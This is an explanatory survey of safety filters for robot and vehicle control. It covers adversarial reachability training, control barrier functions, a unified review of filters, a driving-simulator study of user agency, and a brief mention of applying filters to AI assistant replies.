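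Nguyen and colleagues trained a new adversary in simulation to beat each finished controller. Over 1,000 games, the gameplay filter kept the robot upright in 3% of games against its own adversary and in 84% to 89% against random pushes. The critic filter did so in 44% of games against its own adversary. The researchers point out that the gameplay filter's adversary was also the hardest for the other policies and filters, presumably because it had to learn stronger attacks. This makes the 3% and the 44% hard to compare, but an adversary trained against the gameplay filter can still beat it nearly every time. The researchers conclude that the method should not be solely responsible for a system where failure would be unacceptable.

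### Whether the training converges

Nguyen and colleagues also concede that they have no strong guarantee that the training converges. Each player is learning to beat an opponent that keeps changing, which *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) calls the "moving target" problem. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) notes that Zhang and co-workers found adversarial training can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, which are among the simplest in control theory. *MADR* (2025), which presents a rival method, criticises ISAACS on the same grounds and adds that training ISAACS can need too much data in complex problems.

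A game with two numbers shows what can go wrong. The controller picks $a$ to make the score high, and the adversary picks $b$ to make it low:

$$J(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + 2ab + \tfrac{1}{2}b^2.$$

The adversary's best reply to any $a$ is $b=-2a$, which makes the score $-1.5a^2$, so the controller should pick 0. But while the adversary is still at 0, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}a^2$, and the controller gains by moving away from 0. If both players adjust their numbers in small steps at the same rate, they circle the solution and slowly drift outwards. If the adversary learns three times as fast, they spiral in towards it.

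*MAGICS*, by Justin Wang, Hu, Nguyen and Fisac, builds on this effect. ISAACS already updates its adversary more often than its controller. MAGICS sets the ratio of their learning rates and changes the critic's updates to account for how both policies will respond. Wang and his co-authors prove that training then converges to a local solution, where the adversary cannot gain from a small change to its policy, and the controller cannot gain from a small change to its own once the adversary has responded.

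The proof holds only if training starts close enough to such a solution. It doesn't establish how close, and there is no practical way to check whether a newly initialised network is close enough. A second result shows that points which only look like solutions are unstable, so training is unlikely to get stuck at one, but it may still never reach a real solution. Even if it does, a very different attack might succeed. The exact critic update also takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one in the kind of algorithm that ISAACS uses. Wang and his co-authors therefore used an approximation that takes 1.8 times as much, which the proof doesn't strictly cover.

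MAGICS did better in the experiments, by varying amounts. In a simulated pendulum game against the MAGICS adversary, the MAGICS controller won 66.5% of games and a controller trained with equal learning rates won 61.25%. On a simulated running robot, the corresponding rewards were 1,444 and 990. A Go2 trained with MAGICS stayed up through 25 seconds of pulling that peaked above 120 newtons, while one trained with ISAACS fell at a lower peak. This was a demonstration and did not include a success rate over repeated trials.

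The gradient-free method keeps the two policies from repeatedly adjusting to each other. It sets each control and disturbance input to its upper and lower limits in turn, checks which limit gives the better estimated value for that player, and trains the policies to imitate those choices. This suits systems in which the best action always lies at a limit.

### Intervening earlier and more gently

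The filters in this line of work switch abruptly from the task policy to the fallback policy. In April 2026, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, showed how to use the same training for a smoother filter. A *control barrier function* limits how fast a robot may use up its safety margin. Their version requires

$$\min_{d} Q(x,u,d) \ge \beta\big(V(x)\big), \qquad \beta(r) \le r,$$

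where $Q$ is the smaller of the present margin and the value after action $u$ and disturbance $d$. The function $\beta$ sets how much of the value must remain after each step. Among the actions that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the task policy's proposal.

With $\beta(r)=0.9r$, the value can fall by at most a tenth per decision, and the car makes ten decisions a second. At 10 metres per second and 20 metres from the wall, its value is 10, because it could stop 10 metres short. Driving on lowers the value to 9, which is just allowed. At the next decision, driving on would lower it to 8, below the limit of 8.1, so the filter slows the car slightly. The switching filter would do nothing until the car was 10 metres from the wall, then brake fully.

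Oh and colleagues prove that the exact value function of the safety game meets this condition throughout the largest possible safe set. Earlier robust barrier functions mostly protected only part of that set and needed explicit equations of motion. Here a network learns $Q$ from a simulator, so the designer needs no equations. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also replaces the simulator with a learned model that predicts what happens next. The method stops each imagined run when it strays too far from the training data.

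Finding the worst disturbance for every candidate action would take too long at run time, so a learned adversary estimates it. The adversary is trained against a wide range of controllers and receives the proposed action before choosing a disturbance. As in MAGICS, the guarantee for this learned version is local. If the adversary is at least as harmful as all similar ones, an action that meets the condition against it also does so against them.

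On a simulated pendulum, the learned safe set nearly matched the exact one and was much larger than those of two hand-designed functions. All three filters kept the pendulum safe in 20 runs each, but the learned one let it move more freely. On a simulated Go2 under pushes of up to 50 newtons, the new filter kept the robot safe in all 50 trials. A switching filter based on the learned value kept it safe in 38% of trials, but often switched rapidly between policies and made little progress. The unfiltered task policy kept it safe in 16%.

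Every method in the Go2 test faced the same adversary, which the new filter also uses for its own predictions. On the pendulum, Oh and colleagues computed the worst disturbance separately for each finished filter. They did not do this for the Go2, and a new adversary tailored in this way to the finished gameplay filter beat it in 97% of games.

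## Safety across the whole autonomy stack

Researchers developed many kinds of safety filter separately, under different names. In their 2023 review, *The Safety Filter*, Hsu and colleagues note that people have sometimes reinvented ideas from a neighbouring field. The review describes all the filters in the same terms, which makes it easier to compare them and combine their best parts.

### The parts of a filter

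They describe every safety filter as having a fallback policy, a monitor and an intervention scheme. The monitor checks whether the fallback policy could still keep the robot safe after a proposed action. If it could not, the intervention scheme determines what the robot does instead. It may switch to the fallback policy or look for the smallest change that makes the proposed action acceptable.

| Method | How it checks an action | How it intervenes | When the guarantee holds |
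|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Exact value function | Switches | From every state in the largest safe set, for up to six state variables |
| Control barrier function | A function with a limit on how fast it may fall | Changes the action as little as possible | In a safe set that is usually smaller |
| Model predictive shielding | One rollout of the fallback policy | Switches | If the model is exact |
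| Forward-reachable sets | Every path possible under bounded disturbances | Switches or adjusts | If the disturbances stay within their bounds |
| Learned critic | A neural network's estimate of the value | Usually switches | Never |

Hsu and colleagues then give a general proof that a correctly built filter keeps the robot safe whatever the task policy proposes. The monitor may approve an action only if the robot has not already failed and the fallback policy can keep it safe from every state the action might lead to. If the fallback policy's action would pass this check, the filter must output an action that also passes. The robot therefore always has a safe fallback, even if it never uses it.

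The proof needs a condition that the definitions in the preprint leave out. An overcautious monitor could approve an action and then, a step later, reject even the fallback policy's action, and the definitions don't limit what the filter does after that. The proof holds if the fallback policy always passes the check that follows an approved action. All four filters to which the review applies the theorem meet this condition.

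One of the four protects a robot that has no map. Its sensors confirm which space is free, and the filter rejects any action that would leave the robot unable to stop within that space. The car from the braking example, travelling at 10 metres per second and making ten decisions a second, would need 11 metres of confirmed clear road to keep going, one for the next step and ten for braking. The proof assumes nothing else in the building moves.

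### Control barrier functions

Control barrier functions, which Oh and colleagues used in the 2026 work described above, allow a gentler intervention than switching to the fallback policy at the last moment. A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more only outside the failure set. From every state where $h$ is zero or more, some action must also satisfy

$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha\big(h(x)\big).$$

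Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it may fall, and at zero it may not fall at all, so the states where $h$ is zero or more form a safe set. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as it does for many vehicles, a computer can quickly find the acceptable action closest to the task policy's proposal.

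For the car and the wall, one valid choice is $h = d - 2v$, where $d$ is the distance in metres and $v$ is the speed, up to 10 metres per second. Keeping $h$ at or above zero means the car stays at least two seconds from the wall at its current speed. Under full braking, $h$ changes at a rate of $10 - v$, which is never negative at these speeds. If $\alpha(h)=h$ and the car is 25 metres away at full speed, $h$ is 5 and may fall by at most 5 per second. Holding that speed would lower $h$ by 10 per second, so the filter applies the brakes at half strength. For a car approaching at full speed, this filter starts braking 30 metres from the wall, while an exact switching filter starts at 10 metres.

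This function is easy to write down, but it excludes many safe states. At full speed it requires 20 metres when 10 is enough, and at half speed it requires 10 metres when 2.5 is enough. For a complicated robot, even a cautious function can be hard to find, and Hsu and colleagues judge that existing methods for finding one work only for restricted kinds of system and scale badly. If the exact value function is smooth enough, it would serve as a control barrier function that excludes no safe states. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), which cites the review, covers reachability and control barrier functions together.

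### Computing a smooth filter while the robot runs

The exact value function is impractical to compute for most robots, but a robot needs only the values near the path it is about to take. In *Fast, Smooth, and Safe*, Kumar, Hsu and colleagues (2023) use differential dynamic programming to recompute those values at every control cycle.

The calculation starts with a guessed sequence of actions and simulates the resulting path. Near that path, it replaces the robot's equations of motion with linear ones and approximates the value function with a quadratic. It then works backwards from the end of the path to find better actions, simulates again, and repeats the process until the path stops improving. It doesn't build a grid, so adding a state variable doesn't multiply the work by 100.

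The computed value is a reach-avoid value. The failure set contains the obstacles and everything beyond the road's edges. The target set contains the states from which the car can stop safely by braking fully without changing the steering. Because each plan ends in such a state, the safety guarantee has no time limit. The filter then uses the value as a control barrier function and solves a second, smaller problem to find the acceptable action closest to the task policy's.

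Kumar and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that could only steer, with three state variables, and on one that could also accelerate and brake, with five. They compared it with a switching filter that used the same backward calculation. With a simple task policy on the second car, the switching filter needed an extra limit on the car's heading to prevent U-turns. They report that the smooth filter completed the track every time with or without that limit, although its controls became jerkier when the heading limit and the road boundaries constrained the car at once.

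The method finds only a locally best path, so it may miss a better route on the other side of an obstacle. That would make the filter more cautious than necessary. Both test problems were small enough to solve on a grid, so the simulations provide little evidence of how well the method works on a robot with 36 state variables.

### What a filter must assume about other drivers

Much of a robot's caution comes from modules further up the stack. Suppose one car follows another at 10 metres per second. If the following car's safety filter must allow for the car ahead stopping instantly, it has to leave at least 10 metres, as it would for a wall. If it can assume that the car ahead brakes no harder than the following car can, and that the following car will react within a tenth of a second, one metre is enough. The nine-metre difference depends on what the prediction module can establish about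 the driver ahead, so a better filter alone can't remove it.

Hsu's thesis, *Scaling Full-Stack Safety for Learning-Enabled Robot Autonomy*, presents algorithms that scale to complicated robots and ways to connect the modules of the autonomy stack so that the robot is not needlessly cautious. A safety filter added only after the last module can cause such caution because it has to guard against every possibility that perception and prediction haven't ruled out.

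Hsu and colleagues describe two partial remedies in the review. An adaptive filter narrows the range of behaviour it guards against as it observes another driver, but it usually loses its permanent safety guarantee, because the driver may still do something outside that range. Alternatively, designers can make the planner account for the filter, so that the car avoids situations where the filter would have to intervene. Karen Leung, later Hsu's collaborator at NVIDIA, had tested this with a planner that made a car swerve gently when a radio-controlled car edged towards it.

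At NVIDIA, Hsu worked on predicting where other cars will go. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic can do this, but not in terms that an engineer can interpret. Models built on explicit assumptions about how drivers reason are easier to interpret, but they often scale poorly or fail to capture the variety of human behaviour. *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (2023) keeps the neural network and adds a measure of each driver's responsibility, meaning how much the driver considers others' welfare.

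The measure is *counterfactual*, meaning it compares what a driver did with what the driver could have done. In a simplified example, a driver on a main road slows down and leaves a merging car a gap of 12 metres, when keeping a steady speed would have left 4. The 8 extra metres indicate how much the driver gave up for the other car. A driver who accelerates and cuts the gap to 2 metres would score −2. The result depends on which alternatives count as available, since a driver with a lorry close behind may not be free to brake.

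Hsu and his co-authors compute how each driver's responsibility changes over time, sort the results into levels, and train the prediction network to associate its hidden variables with those levels. The network can then link a predicted path to a level, so an engineer can see whether it predicts that a driver will give way. The researchers apparently treated responsibility for safety and for courtesy separately, judging by how *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) describes earlier work.

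The researchers adapted an existing prediction model and tested it on nuScenes, a dataset of real traffic. They report that the measure let them analyse recorded traffic and that the model's predictions were interpretable and accurate. They tested only prediction, so the results don't establish that a car using the model would drive less cautiously or more safely.

Hsu also worked on deadlocks, in which two agents wait for each other. *Emergent Coordination through Game-Induced Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* (2023) treats each agent's preference between options as an "opinion" that changes over time. It uses the values of a game between the agents to drive those changes until the deadlock breaks.

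### Whether filters reduce performance

The review argues that an ideal safety filter does not make a robot worse at its task, although many researchers expect filters to do so. Fisac's lab, without Hsu, extended this argument to robots that learn by trial and error. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy trained with an ideal filter switched on can do as well in the long run as the best policy that never fails.

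Their proof treats the filter as part of the environment. The filtered environment is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which some actions have different effects, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on this one. The filter replaces each unsafe action, which makes every policy safe, and it passes safe actions unchanged, so every safe policy remains available. The best policy in the filtered environment therefore earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original one.

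The safety filter has to be on during training. If a robot learns to reach its charger through a forbidden doorway and its designer adds the filter afterwards, the robot will keep heading for the doorway and the filter will keep stopping it. A robot trained with the filter on learns that it can't get through the doorway and that it has to take another route.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every training run starts in the largest safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that the rules of the environment don't change over time. It doesn't establish how quickly the robot learns, and it doesn't cover a filter that blocks some safe actions, which may include the ones the best policy needs.

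Oh, Nguyen and colleagues tested imperfect filters on a simulated wheeled robot that had to either drive to a goal between pillars or circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. With a filter that used rollouts, the robot never broke a safety rule during any of the five training runs per task. With a filter that relied on a neural network's value estimate, it sometimes broke the rules, but less often than without a filter. On the goal task, both filtered policies earned about as much reward as an unfiltered one. On the circle task, the policy trained with the rollout filter learned faster and earned more reward, probably because the filter kept it from wasting time hitting the wall.

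These conditions were favourable because the wheeled robot can make itself safe by stopping, which a legged robot in mid-stride can't do. For most robots, nobody can compute the perfect filter that the theorem assumes, so the objection still applies to the filters people can build.

### Whether filters take control from people

A filter that takes the wheel from a human driver only at the last moment may be safe but unwelcome. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 83 university volunteers in a racing simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They drove a BMW round a simulated Silverstone circuit with one slower car to overtake. Hsu was not an author, but the filters build on the methods in his review.

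One group of 29 drove with a filter that switched to the fallback policy at the last moment. Another 29 had a gradual filter, which used the same learned value function but changed the driver's input as little as its barrier condition allowed. The remaining 25 had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, then ten minutes in their assigned condition, then another five without help. The researchers told all of them that they might receive AI assistance in the middle session, so that the groups wouldn't differ in whether they expected help.

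With the gradual filter, drivers had almost no failures, and they left the track significantly less often than drivers without a filter. The two filters did not differ significantly in safety. The gradual filter's lower collision rate and slightly faster lap times were not statistically significant.

The gradual filter intervened during 30.3% of the session, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter. But it changed the driver's input less, by an average of 0.184 compared with 0.305, on a scale where steering, throttle and brake each run from −1 to 1. Its drivers had a smoother ride and reported feeling significantly more in control than those with the switching filter. They were also more satisfied than either of the other groups. This suggests that people mind the size and abruptness of an intervention more than how often it happens.

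The researchers conclude that the gradual filter did not compromise drivers' sense of control compared with having no filter, but the evidence for this is weaker. Unassisted drivers reported the strongest sense of control. The difference was not statistically significant, but a modest loss could easily go undetected in groups of 25 and 29 people. The simulator also didn't move, so drivers couldn't feel the braking. According to Oh, Lidard and colleagues, long use of the filter might make drivers depend on it and slow the development of their own skills.

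### Beyond robots

Hsu's own published work concerns physical systems. *Human-AI Safety* (2024), which cites the review, applies the idea of a safety filter to conversations with AI. In a hypothetical example, the filter changes an assistant's reply so that it specifies a microwave-safe bowl before the user is harmed.
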